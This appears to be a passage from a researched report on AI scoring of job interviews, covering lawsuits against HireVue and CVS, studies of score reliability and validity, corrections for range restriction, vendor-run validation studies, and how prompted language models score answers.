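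### The lawsuits

Candidates also went to court, using laws written for other technologies. In Massachusetts, a job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS under the state's law against lie-detector tests in hiring. ClassAction.org, a site that recruits people for lawsuits, describes the case in *AI Job Screening, Interview & Hiring Lawsuits*. The applicant alleged that CVS required HireVue interviews in which software from another company, Affectiva, tracked smiles and smirks to help produce an "employability score". The score supposedly included a candidate's "innate sense of integrity and honor". CVS settled privately in July 2024, so no trial tested whether scoring a face for integrity amounts to a lie-detector test.

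Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to notify people in writing and get a written release before collecting their biometric data, such as a scan of facial geometry. In *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), Kristen Deyerler, who had applied to the tutoring company Varsity Tutors in 2019, alleged that HireVue scanned her face without doing either. She sued on behalf of everyone in Illinois whose biometric data HireVue had collected through its interviews. The law allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, so a claim covering thousands of candidates could be very expensive.

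A company can comply with this law and still sell a worthless score. Deyerler's own complaint says that a single signed sheet of paper is enough to comply. Illinois also has a law specifically for these products, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect on 1 January 2020. Drage and Mackereth report that it requires companies to say what general types of characteristics the software uses to judge candidates. A candidate might therefore learn that the software used facial expressions but still have no evidence that they are a valid basis for judging applicants.

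### Faces and voices in 2026

It is unclear whether any vendor still scores candidates' faces or voices in 2026. HireVue no longer does either in its interview scores, and the European Union has banned most software that infers people's emotions at work. Video analysis continued after 2021. In November 2023, Retorio (2023) announced a €9 million investment in a coaching product that analyses video to train sales, service and leadership staff.

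An employer can ask a vendor which inputs its model uses. If they include video, the employer can easily repeat the Bavarian experiment by adding a bookshelf to a recording and scoring it again.

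## Do the scores measure the qualities they are named after?

Dropping facial analysis removed one irrelevant influence on candidates' scores, but a "teamwork" score based only on words can still measure something other than teamwork. Hickman and colleagues reviewed the research and found no evidence that scores from automated video interviews were even reliable. They therefore built their own scoring models and tested how well these measured the Big Five personality traits, which vendors often claim to assess.

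### Observers' ratings or self-reports?

The 1,073 mock interviews came from 324 online workers and two groups of students, of 432 and 317. Each group answered different questions. Some of the online workers talked about their dream job. One group of students described times when they had led others or worked in a team, and the other answered five questions, one for each trait. The agreeableness question, for example, was about a co-worker who asks for help with an important project.

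Between three and seven trained students watched each recording and rated the person on the five traits. Most participants also described themselves in a questionnaire. For each group, the researchers trained one model per trait to predict the observers' ratings and another to predict the self-reports. They tested each model on people from the same group who had been left out of the training data, and then on the other two groups. The second test matters because some vendors let employers write their own questions.

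| What the model learned to predict | Average correlation, same group | Average correlation, other groups and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' ratings | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Self-reports | 0.12 | 0.07 |

At a correlation of 0.37, the software puts two randomly chosen people in the same order as the observers about 62% of the time. At 0.07, it does so 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

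The correlations behind these averages differ widely between traits. Within the same group, the correlation with observers' ratings was 0.65 for extraversion but only 0.27 for emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). The models' average correlation with self-reported conscientiousness was 0.01.

For *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues asked 710 people to record a mock interview with eight questions about extraversion and conscientiousness. Here too, the models explained more of the variation in observers' ratings of these traits (32%, a correlation of roughly 0.57) than in self-reports (12%, roughly 0.35). They explained the most variation, 44%, in ratings of how well people performed in the interview.

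Their self-report models did better than those of Hickman and colleagues, possibly in part because of the choice of questions. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that models explained more of the variation in a trait when people answered questions relevant to it.

### Why observers' ratings are easier to predict

The observers and the software worked from the same few minutes of video. If a loud voice made an observer think that somebody was extraverted, the software could measure that loudness too. People who fill in a questionnaire can draw on years of memories, most of which never come up in an interview.

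People answered related questions on the questionnaire consistently, so careless answers don't explain the gap. The human observers' ratings also correlated weakly with self-reports, at 0.33 for extraversion and 0.09 for conscientiousness.

Psychologists distinguish a person's identity, which is how she sees herself, from her reputation, which is how others see her. A model trained on observers' ratings estimates a narrow kind of reputation, the impression a person makes on strangers in a short recording. An employer that buys a "conscientiousness" score from such a model gets an estimate of how conscientious the candidate seems to strangers.

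First impressions can be accurate, and the cues the models used were mostly sensible. In all three groups, people got higher extraversion scores if they talked more, louder and faster. Phrases containing "help" raised agreeableness scores. Conscientiousness scores rose with longer words and fell with words such as "OK" and "yes". But observers may share mistaken beliefs about what such cues mean. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that the models' consistency across groups could partly reflect shared stereotypes, including some about appearance.

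School records offer a check that doesn't depend on observers. Conscientious students tend to get better grades, so a good measure of conscientiousness should correlate with them. The software's conscientiousness scores correlated with the students' high-school grades at between 0.09 and 0.21, and with college grades at between −0.05 and 0.11. The ordinary questionnaire correlated more strongly with high-school grades, at 0.22 and 0.25 in the two groups of students. The software's correlations with grades are weak evidence that it measures conscientiousness.

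### Would a second recording get the same score?

To test reliability, Hickman and colleagues had another 99 students answer the same questions twice, typically 11 days apart. Scores from the models trained on observers' ratings correlated at an average of 0.50 between the two recordings. Extraversion was the most stable at 0.70, followed by conscientiousness at 0.65, openness at 0.52 and agreeableness at 0.43. Emotional stability had a correlation of only 0.23.

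If an employer advanced the top-scoring half of candidates, and the score had a reliability of 0.50, about one in three of those who passed would fail on a second attempt. With a reliability of 0.23, more than two in five would fail.

Human interviewers are not very consistent either. Hickman and colleagues cite a study of 2,060 people in which ratings from interviews a year apart had correlations of 0.26 to 0.35. Personality questionnaires are much more stable, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 over six years in another study they cite.

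Koutsoumpis and colleagues waited seven months between recordings and describe their scores as somewhat stable, but less reliable than personnel selection requires. People can change in seven months, so some of that instability may be real. Instability over 11 days is much more likely to come from the interview or the scoring. *Can large language models assess personality* (2024) also reports insufficient reliability between repeated interviews, so general-purpose language models don't necessarily solve the problem.

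Hickman and colleagues then made the test harder. They compared a person's score on the first recording with her score on the second from a different model, trained on a different group of people but meant to measure the same trait. For the models trained on observers' ratings, the average correlations were:

| Trait | Same model, two recordings | Different models, two recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.66 |
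| Conscientiousness | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Changing the model made little difference to the correlation for extraversion but more than halved it for agreeableness. Two vendors could therefore both train their software on human ratings and still sell "agreeableness" scores that rank the same candidates very differently.

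A score can also fail to measure the quality it is named after when a developer takes it from another setting. In 2019, Hickman and others applied a personality model developed on Twitter posts to transcripts of mock interviews. They found no evidence that it measured extraversion or conscientiousness, and its neuroticism scores were related to people's ratings in the opposite direction to the one expected.

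### From mock interviews to real ones

No jobs were at stake in these mock interviews, and SIOP points out that most of the people Hickman and colleagues studied were students. Real applicants have more reason to rehearse and exaggerate. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues combined earlier studies of personality tests in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* and found that the tests were consistently more valid when little was at stake. Interview scores may also be less valid when people are competing for a real job.

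In *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained models on transcripts and interviewer ratings from low-stakes interviews, then used them to score 107 people in real, high-stakes interviews. The scores matched interviewers' ratings more closely than applicants' self-descriptions or their references' ratings. The models could therefore still reproduce interviewers' impressions when jobs were at stake. People who knew the applicants saw them differently, though references may also be generous.

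Stevenor and colleagues also had supervisors' later ratings of job performance for 25 people. The correlations with the software's scores were weak to moderate, and none was statistically significant.

A sample of 25 is too small for the result to count for or against the software. With that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.30 would be useful in hiring, but if the study had found one, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, would have run from −0.11 to 0.62. The score could then have been slightly harmful, useless or exceptionally good. A study of 25 people would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about 70% of the time, and it would take about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

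### Scoring written answers

Employers had evidence on written answers before they had much on video. In *Initial Investigation Into Computer Scoring of Candidate Essays for Personnel Selection* (2016), Campion, Campion and colleagues studied 41,429 people who applied to a large federal government employer over six years. Each applicant wrote six answers of about 200 words, describing accomplishments that showed competencies such as leadership and critical thinking. Three trained raters scored every applicant on each competency.

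The software of the time extracted common words and phrases, and a researcher then grouped those with similar meanings by hand, so that "teamwork" and "working in teams" would count as the same thing. Without this grouping, the software's scores correlated with the raters' in the low 0.40s. The researcher spent more than 200 hours raising the correlation to about 0.60, and most of that time went on the last few hundredths.

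The final correlations averaged 0.64 across the six competencies, and were only slightly lower for applicants whose data the researchers had held back. They were also similar in two later rounds of hiring, with about 2,200 applicants in each. But the raters and the software also had information about each applicant's education, work history and test scores. The accomplishment answers alone gave correlations of 0.49 to 0.54.

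Campion and colleagues also read the 100 leadership answers that the software scored furthest above the raters' scores and the 100 it scored furthest below. The software gave high scores to some applicants who used the right words but described poor leadership, such as being harsh with their team or relying on force, and to others who merely listed their past jobs. It gave low scores to some good answers that were unusual or used unexpected words. These extreme cases don't show how common such errors were, but they show that the software could match raters fairly well overall without recognising good leadership.

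Scores from newer language models depend less on particular words. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* tests several ways of scoring personality from written answers by comparing the scores with people's descriptions of themselves. Agreement was highest for large language models that the researchers had trained further for the task and lowest for those without such training, though every method showed some validity. Models without further training have done better on other material. In *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring*, they scored video diaries and spontaneous streams of thought from people who weren't trying to impress an employer. Their scores agreed with those people's self-descriptions about as well as other people's ratings typically do.

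### One general impression under several names

If a candidate's report gives her 4.1 for communication, 3.6 for teamwork and 3.2 for problem solving, a recruiter will probably conclude that she communicates better than she solves problems. That conclusion is reasonable only if the scores measure different things.

Scores for different competencies often overlap heavily. In the study of written answers, the software's scores for the six competencies had an average correlation of 0.64 with one another, compared with 0.57 for the human raters' scores. At HireVue, Liff and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.66 between the software and human ratings of the same competency, and 0.58 between different competencies.

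If six scores all correlate at 0.64, a single overall dimension accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.64) / 6, or 70%, of their variation. The differences between a candidate's scores are then hard to measure. When two scores vary by the same amount, the reliability of the difference between them is

(average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.70 and correlate at 0.64, the reliability of the difference between them is (0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.17. More than four-fifths of the variation in the differences a recruiter sees would then be measurement error.

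Some overlap is expected, because people who are good at one part of a job are often good at others. The software in the written-answer study also measured more than a general impression. Its score for a competency correlated on average 0.65 with raters' scores for the same competency and 0.43 with their scores for different ones. If it had measured only a general impression, those two figures would have been much closer.

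The video models of Hickman and colleagues also separated traits better than the human interviewers in an earlier study they cite. In that study, ratings of different traits from one interview were more closely related than two measures of the same trait. The third group's questions had each targeted a single trait, but when the researchers applied that group's models to the other groups, the scores still correlated slightly more with the same software's scores for other traits (about 0.39) than with observers' ratings of the same trait (0.36).

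The training method contributes to the problem because it does nothing to keep each model's scores independent of the qualities that other models measure. If raters give fluent people high marks for everything, every model will learn to give fluent people high scores.

Length is another likely cause. Stevenor and colleagues found large correlations between the number of words people spoke and their scores for every trait except emotional stability. Their models used a modern language model, so even a more sophisticated way of measuring meaning did not remove the influence of length.

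A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it contains more evidence. In *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning*, Hickman, Herde and colleagues (2023) sensibly suggest that length should not be more closely related to the software's scores than to human ratings. An employer could ask a vendor for both correlations, along with the correlations between the software's scores for different competencies.

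### Can software be better than a human rater?

Researchers often report that software scores answers as well as people do. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Koenig et al., 2023) describes software that scored spoken answers to a job simulation at least as reliably as human raters did. Such claims should be treated with caution because one common way of testing them favours the software.

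Campion and colleagues used this test to compare the software with a single rater. The software's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the combined scores of three raters. The reliability of a single rater, which is roughly how well two individual raters agree with each other, was 0.61. The software therefore appears slightly better than a person.

The average of several raters' scores is easier to predict than one rater's score, because averaging cancels out many of the raters' individual quirks and leaves the judgment they share. If individual raters correlate with one another at only 0.25, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.63. Software that correlates at 0.70 with the raters' shared judgment would then correlate at 0.55 with their average, more than twice the correlation between individual raters.

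A fairer comparison is with a new human rater, whose scores would also be compared with the panel's average. If single ratings have reliability r and the panel has k raters, the new rater's expected correlation with the panel is

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

This gives the third column below.

| Study | One rater with another | New rater with the panel (calculated) | Software with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
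| Campion and colleagues, written answers | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Hickman and colleagues, online workers | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Hickman and colleagues, third group | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On this comparison, the software did somewhat worse than a new rater on written answers, clearly worse with the online workers, and about as well in the third group, where the human raters agreed least. These results are averages across traits, and the software did much better on extraversion than on the others. An employer may still reasonably prefer the software because it is far cheaper than training and paying another rater.

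Even perfect agreement with a panel of raters would not prove that a score is valid. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between raters but keeps the errors they share. If every rater gives confident speakers an extra half point for teamwork, the average will include that half point no matter how many raters there are.

To find out whether software can replace a human assessor, researchers need to compare the scores from both with a measure that doesn't come from the panel. Hickman, Herde and colleagues did this with 96 business students who each took part in 18 three-minute role-plays. Replacing one or more of the human assessors with software did not noticeably reduce how well the scores predicted a separate outcome, though 96 people is a small sample for detecting a difference.

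The written-answer study includes a larger comparison. Some applicants went on to a group discussion, a management exercise and a structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and is rated on the same scale. The software's earlier scores correlated with their results at 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the human raters' scores. After correction for range restriction, the figures were 0.30 and 0.17. Software trained to imitate raters can therefore predict an outside measure better than the raters do, perhaps because it applies the same weights to everyone. But the outside measure was another set of selection tests, so the comparison doesn't show which applicants did the job well.

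## Do the scores predict how people perform in the job?

Automated scores modestly predict performance in the few jobs for which researchers have published results. In the two most detailed studies, the scores' correlations with supervisors' ratings, sales or customer surveys ranged from 0.08 to 0.27. Higher scorers tended to do somewhat better, with many exceptions. One study was by a vendor testing its own product, and the other was by an employer testing software on its own staff.

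### HireVue's five employers

In HireVue's 2024 study, Liff and colleagues built fifteen text-only scoring models, one for each competency, using answers from real applicants for a wide range of US jobs. The models' agreement with trained raters averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.55 for team orientation to 0.74 for compassion. The weaker agreement on team orientation is a concern for anyone relying on a "teamwork" score.

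To measure reliability, the researchers compared the scores of applicants who had answered questions on the same competency twice, on average about six weeks apart. The two scores correlated at 0.72 on average, compared with the 0.50 that Hickman and colleagues found for personality scores. Safety scores were the least stable, at 0.51, and communication scores the most, at 0.82, partly because the software scores communication across every answer. But some of these applicants were reapplying for a job they had failed to get. If they repeated a rehearsed answer, the scores would look more stable than they are for people who tell a different story each time.

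The researchers then compared interview scores with performance at five organizations:

| Job | Measure of performance | Design | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-insurance sales by phone | Revenue relative to marketing cost | Predictive | 228 | 0.27 |
| Sporting-goods call centre | Mix of supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | Predictive | 165 | 0.23 |
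| Insurance customer service | Customer satisfaction survey | Concurrent | 259 | 0.26 |
| Maintenance in manufacturing | Supervisor's rating | Predictive | 292 | 0.20 |
| Insurance customer service | Supervisor's rating | Predictive | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is 0.24. If the true correlation is similar in all five jobs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.29, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce this result. With a correlation of 0.24, if two employees are chosen at random, the one with the higher score is the better performer about 58% of the time.

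Liff and colleagues conclude that the scores can predict performance across a wide variety of jobs and industries. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because four of the five jobs are in call centres. Speaking clearly is a large part of that work, so an interview that rewards clear speech has an advantage there. Maintenance workers, the only group outside call centres, had the lowest correlation, at 0.20, though that is respectable for such crude measures. Their interview scores came from a single answer about safety, and supervisors rated them on a three-point scale.

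The sales and customer-survey results are also encouraging because they don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. These two outcomes had the highest correlations with the software's scores. We would expect them to have lower correlations if the software only identified people whom managers like.

### Amazon's recent hires

Amazon tested its software on people it had already hired. Liu and colleagues invited 9,940 interns and recent graduates in professional jobs, such as software engineers and product managers, and 3,174 took part. Participants recorded spoken replies to five workplace scenarios as if they were applying for a job like their own. In return, they received an icon on their internal company profile.

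The performance results come from only 290 of the 3,174 participants. Of the full group, 1,709 had ratings from enough experts, and the researchers used 1,196 of those to train the model. Among the others with enough expert ratings, they could compare scores with managers' ratings for 290.

Managers answered four questions about each person's overall performance and eleven about interpersonal and decision-making skills. The software's scores for individual skills correlated with these ratings at 0.08 to 0.21. Its overall score, the average of seven skills, correlated at 0.12 with overall performance and 0.15 with the ratings of interpersonal and decision-making skills. The score for oral communication was the best predictor of both. The number of words in an answer had almost no relation to either, so answer length does not explain the software's predictions.

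The human experts' overall scores did no better, correlating at 0.13 with overall performance and 0.14 with the narrower ratings. Replacing the panel of trained psychologists with software therefore did not visibly weaken prediction, but the panel's scores had predicted little to begin with. Liu and colleagues describe their uncorrected results as "lower than desired". They suggest that the simulation may have covered too narrow a set of skills, and that Amazon's earlier selection had left less variation to predict.

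### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Amazon's paper also gives corrected correlations of 0.17 to 0.25. Researchers correct correlations because the raw figure can understate how closely a score is related to performance itself.

One reason is that managers' ratings contain error. When two supervisors rate the same employee, their ratings correlate at only about 0.52, according to the 1996 analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt that Liu and colleagues cite. To estimate the correlation with an error-free rating, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the rating's reliability. For HireVue's average, this gives

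0.24 / √0.52 = 0.24 / 0.72 ≈ 0.33

The figure of 0.52 is the reliability of supervisors' ratings, though, and only two of HireVue's five outcomes consisted entirely of such ratings. The average correlation for those two is 0.21, which the correction raises to 0.29. The reliability of a customer survey or a sales figure could be quite different.

The correction also assumes that the error in ratings is random. If supervisors and the software both overrate confident talkers, that shared bias would raise the original correlation, and dividing by 0.72 would magnify that increase.

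### Correcting for the people nobody hired

The other common correction is for range restriction, which is needed because employers have performance records only for the people they hired. At HireVue's last insurance call centre, the demographic figures cover more than 12,000 applicants, but the performance figures only 180 people.

If an employer hired directly on the score, the standard correction is

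corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where u is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. With bell-shaped scores, hiring only the top half gives u = 1.66. If the score played no part in hiring, and nothing related to it did either, u is 1 and the correlation doesn't change. Here is what each assumption does to HireVue's 0.24:

| | Score played no part in hiring | Employer hired only the top-scoring half |
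|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ratings observed | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with error-free ratings, assuming reliability of 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The same data can therefore produce a headline figure more than twice as large as the one the researchers measured. Liff and colleagues made no corrections because they had little information about how the employers had combined the scores with other tests and interviews. They were right not to, since they could only have guessed at u.

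Psychologists disagree about how much to correct for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that earlier summaries of hiring research had systematically overcorrected. Those summaries often took the amount of restriction from studies where employers had hired on a test and applied it to every study, including concurrent ones in which the test had played no part in hiring. With less correction, the estimated validity of structured interviews fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Others argue that current employees have nearly always passed some kind of selection and that the weakest may have left, so making no correction would understate how well a score works among applicants.

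Amazon's study was concurrent, but its participants had passed a series of assessments and structured interviews, so some correction for range restriction is reasonable. Correcting only for unreliable ratings would raise the overall score's correlation with overall performance from 0.12 to about 0.17. The published corrected figure is 0.23, so the correction for range restriction accounts for roughly half of the increase. The 0.17 figure is the better estimate for a reader who doubts that correction.

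### Compared with human interviewers

Sackett and colleagues found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.32 across 105 results for structured interviews scored by people. HireVue's uncorrected correlation is 0.24, three-quarters as large. Comparing HireVue's corrected 0.33 with the uncorrected 0.32 for people would misleadingly make the two look equal.

Even the fair comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from a much larger body of research on different jobs and different interviews. Liff and colleagues acknowledge that no one independently rated the answers at HireVue's five employers, so nobody knows whether people would have predicted performance better from the same recordings. A live interviewer may also learn more by asking follow-up questions. Amazon's study did compare people and software on the same answers, and found the two about equal.

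### What a correlation of 0.25 is worth

Suppose 500 people apply for 100 jobs and half of them would do the job well. If the employer chose at random, about 50 of the 100 people hired would succeed. Now suppose it hires the 100 top scorers instead. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the results depend on the correlation like this:

| Correlation with performance | Successes among the 100 hired | Rejected people who would have succeeded |
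|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 200 of 400 |
| 0.12 | 57 | 193 of 400 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 186 of 400 |
| 0.32 | 68 | 182 of 400 |

At 0.25, the employer gets 14 more good workers than it would by hiring at random. That can be worth a lot of money to a call centre that hires thousands of people a year, especially if scoring each interview costs very little. But almost half of the rejected applicants would have done the job well, and any of them could reasonably say that the score revealed little about her.

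The gain is smaller if the employer uses the score only to remove the weakest candidates. HireVue's default colour bands mark the bottom third red. At a correlation of 0.25, about 39% of the people in that band would have succeeded in the job. Rejecting all of them raises the success rate among the remaining applicants from 50% to about 55%. The employer has a third fewer interviews to conduct, which may be its main reason for buying the software, but it learns little about who is good at the job.

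These figures also compare using the interview score with choosing at random. Most employers already have a résumé and perhaps a test, so they need to know how much the interview score adds to those.

### Does the score add anything new?

**Incremental validity** is the improvement in prediction from adding a new score to the information an employer already has. Liu and colleagues tested it on 135 people in a single job at Amazon. The company's existing assessments explained 2.4% of the variation in performance ratings, and adding the automated scores raised this to 5.2%.

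The gain more than doubled the variation explained, but the starting figure was very low and the evidence for the gain is weak. Its p-value was 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance. In a sample of 135, even adding a column of random numbers as a predictor would typically raise the variation explained by about 0.7 percentage points. The existing assessments had also helped decide who got hired, so range restriction probably made them look less predictive than they are among applicants.

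In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues found that personality scores from a chatbot interview did not improve predictions of job performance beyond those from an ordinary personality questionnaire. The chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions about past behaviour at work, and they typed their answers. The researchers scored the answers for the Big Five traits in two ways, with a model trained on human ratings and with Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model.

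The scores helped predict how often people said they did extra things for colleagues and their organization, such as showing new employees around. Among the working adults, the trained model's agreeableness score explained a further 10% of the variation in this behaviour. Neither scoring method significantly improved predictions of job performance for any trait in either group.

This is weak evidence against such software. None of the participants was applying for a job, and their answers averaged only 48 words, compared with 166 in earlier interviews with human interviewers. They also rated their own performance, on items such as "I am very competent at what I do". This gives an advantage to questionnaires, in which people also describe themselves.

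The positive findings also need caution. The researchers ran 120 tests, covering five traits, six outcomes, two groups and two scoring methods. About 20 were significant, when chance alone would typically produce six. Some of the gains are therefore probably real, but it is hard to know which.

### Following applicants for a year

The best independent evidence comes from university economists who followed real applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. A commercial tool and professional recruiters each scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The economists don't name the tool, but its language model, competencies and training method all match HireVue's.

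About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. The table gives the change in each outcome, in percentage points, for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher:

| Outcome a year later | Higher software score | Higher recruiter score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| Had found work, among those unemployed at the start | +7.9 | +1.2 |
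| Held a senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The software's score was a significant predictor of all three outcomes. It still predicted who got a new job after the researchers controlled for the recruiters' scores and an automated score of each résumé, so the interview added information. But the correlations with getting a new job were again weak, at about 0.14 for the software's scores and about 0.08 for the recruiters' scores.

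Avery and colleagues say that the software predicted success substantially better than the recruiters did. Their own tests support this less firmly than the table suggests. The difference between software and recruiters is not significant at the usual 5% level for new jobs or for finding work. It is significant only for seniority, which the researchers had not registered as an outcome in advance. Seniority also has a weakness as a measure, because someone who was already a senior programmer when she applied would count as a success without having advanced.

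The study offers a plausible reason why software might do better than recruiters. Recruiters who liked a candidate's first answer tended to like the other four. Their scores for different answers correlated above 0.80, while the software's correlated at only about 0.5. Each further answer improved the software's predictions but barely changed the recruiters'. The scores recruiters gave late in the day were also less predictive.

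None of these outcomes measures job performance. A person gets a new job by impressing an employer, often in another interview, and may then do the job badly. According to Avery and colleagues, more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the interview platform, so some of the applicants' later employers may have scored them with the same software. If so, the scores would predict who got hired partly because employers used them to decide whom to hire.

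### Experiments in which AI only asks the questions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, but it tested AI interviewers rather than automated scoring. The researchers worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters judged the interviews and used them, along with a standardized test, to decide whom to hire.

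AI-led interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews did. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), a blog post quoting the study's abstract, reports 18% more job starts and 17% higher 30-day retention among all applicants. Because job starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, new workers hired through AI interviews were about as likely to stay for 30 days as those hired through human interviews.

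In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired, though Zhao and Wei point out that this result is narrower than the main findings. The AI interviews were more consistent and gathered more information relevant to hiring. These results are good evidence that an AI can conduct a useful interview, but they can't show whether software should score one.

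*Better Together* (2025) describes a related experiment in which recruiters received an AI-written report on each candidate's interview. Success meant that a candidate then passed an interview with a hiring manager who didn't know which candidates had taken the AI interview. This is a fair test of whether the report helps recruiters choose people whom managers will like, but the managers made their decisions before anyone had started work.

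The full title of *Better job application systems* (2025) can also mislead, because it refers to assessing "measures of job performance" from recorded interviews, while the prototype estimates general mental ability. That ability is related to performance in many jobs, but researchers still need to compare a score that tracks it with how people do the work.

### How much should an employer trust the companies' own studies?

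Four of the five researchers behind HireVue's study worked for the company, and all seven behind Amazon's worked for Amazon. Their numbers are worth taking seriously because the researchers had data that outsiders lack, both studies were published in journals, and both report unflattering results, including Amazon's low correlations and the heavy overlap between HireVue's competencies.

The main worry is selective publication. HireVue has had hundreds of customers, and Liff and colleagues report on five without saying whether the company had run other studies. They did not register their analysis in advance. All five correlations were significant at the 1% level. This isn't suspicious in itself, because with samples of these sizes and a true correlation of 0.24 in every case, all five would reach that level about two times in five. But it doesn't rule out unpublished studies with disappointing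 results.

Vendors' marketing reports deserve less weight. *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), a company white paper, reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 between interview scores and "job-related outcomes". The highest, for flight attendants, compares scores with hiring outcomes, so it shows that the software could predict whom an airline would hire but doesn't measure how those people treated passengers. The other outcomes include sales (0.25 and 0.42), drivers' safety behaviour (0.34) and whether shop staff stayed for a year (0.29). These are worth predicting, but the white paper gives only an "initial sample size" for each, so a reader can't tell how many people's performance each correlation is based on.

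Custom models may predict an employer's own outcome better than HireVue's general competency models do. The most striking example is the teacher model of Rottman and colleagues, whose scores had a correlation of 0.556 with performance ratings. If those ratings were as unreliable as supervisors' ratings usually are, the corrected correlation would be about 0.77. That is much higher than the corrected correlation of 0.63 that the white paper cites for a mental ability test and a structured interview combined, so the result needs to be replicated with another employer's teachers before anyone relies on it.

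Supervisors can also distort a result unintentionally if they have seen the interview scores. A new employee's score may influence the rating the supervisor gives three months later, and the score will then appear to have predicted a rating it helped to cause. A buyer should ask whether supervisors knew the scores.

### Other jobs and later versions

HireVue's results can give some confidence to an employer that hires insurance agents by phone, but much less to one that hires nurses or accountants. The competencies may have the same names in every job, but what predicts success can differ, and the published studies cover too few kinds of work to show how much. The low correlations among Amazon's professionals are a reason not to assume that 0.24 applies to every job.

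Updates create a similar problem. Liff and colleagues tested a particular combination of transcription software, language model and weights. If a vendor replaces any of these, some candidates will get different scores, and the correlation with performance will have been measured on an earlier version. Showing that the new scores closely match the old ones isn't quite enough. Even if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, a correlation of 0.24 between the old scores and performance is mathematically compatible with a correlation anywhere from −0.21 to 0.64 for the new scores. The extremes are very unlikely, but a modest drop in the correlation would be easy to miss.

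A vendor that has kept the recordings from its earlier studies, with candidates' permission, can check this cheaply by scoring them with the new version and comparing the new scores with the performance records it already holds.

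## What changes when a general-purpose language model does the scoring?

HireVue and Amazon validated models they trained for one purpose, on answers that people had rated. According to HireVue's *The science behind AI scored*, the company's psychologists evaluated tens of thousands of candidates' answers to build its models. A vendor can now skip this stage by giving a general-purpose large language model a prompt (written instructions, usually including a rubric).

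The older evidence doesn't carry over to a product that prompts a general-purpose language model. The correlation of 0.24 with job performance comes from HireVue's trained models, and a prompted model may rank candidates differently even if it uses the same rubric. The vendor needs new evidence that the scores are stable, agree with trained raters and predict job performance. Most of the research so far covers only stability and agreement. An exception, the chatbot study by Sylvara and colleagues, found some evidence that a language model's scores improve on a personality questionnaire in predicting work-related outcomes, though not job performance itself.

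*Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could judge the personalities of 685 people from simulated interviews. Neither model was trained for the task, but their judgments were about as valid as those of a model built for it, or more so. However, the judgments were much better for some traits than for others, and not stable enough between interviews.

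### What a prompt leaves open

A prompt for scoring the call-centre candidate's answer might read:

> Rate this interview answer for teamwork on a scale from 1 to 5.
> 5: The candidate describes a specific problem, what she did to help her team, and the result.
> 3: The candidate describes what she did to help her team, but not the result.
> 1: The candidate describes no teamwork, or describes behaviour that harmed her team.
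> Give the rating, then one sentence explaining it.

The candidate said that she and her team calmed an angry customer. Her answer gives the result but not her own part in it, and the rubric doesn't cover that case. One model might score it 2 and another 3, and both would be following the instructions.

Published prompts also have gaps. The prompt in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes all five points on its scale, but the difference between a 3 and a 4 depends partly on whether the answer has "some" or "many" good examples. A candidate with one excellent example could score a point lower than one with four ordinary examples. The prompt also uses clarity, relevance and depth as criteria for every competency, so a candidate may get a higher teamwork score for speaking clearly.

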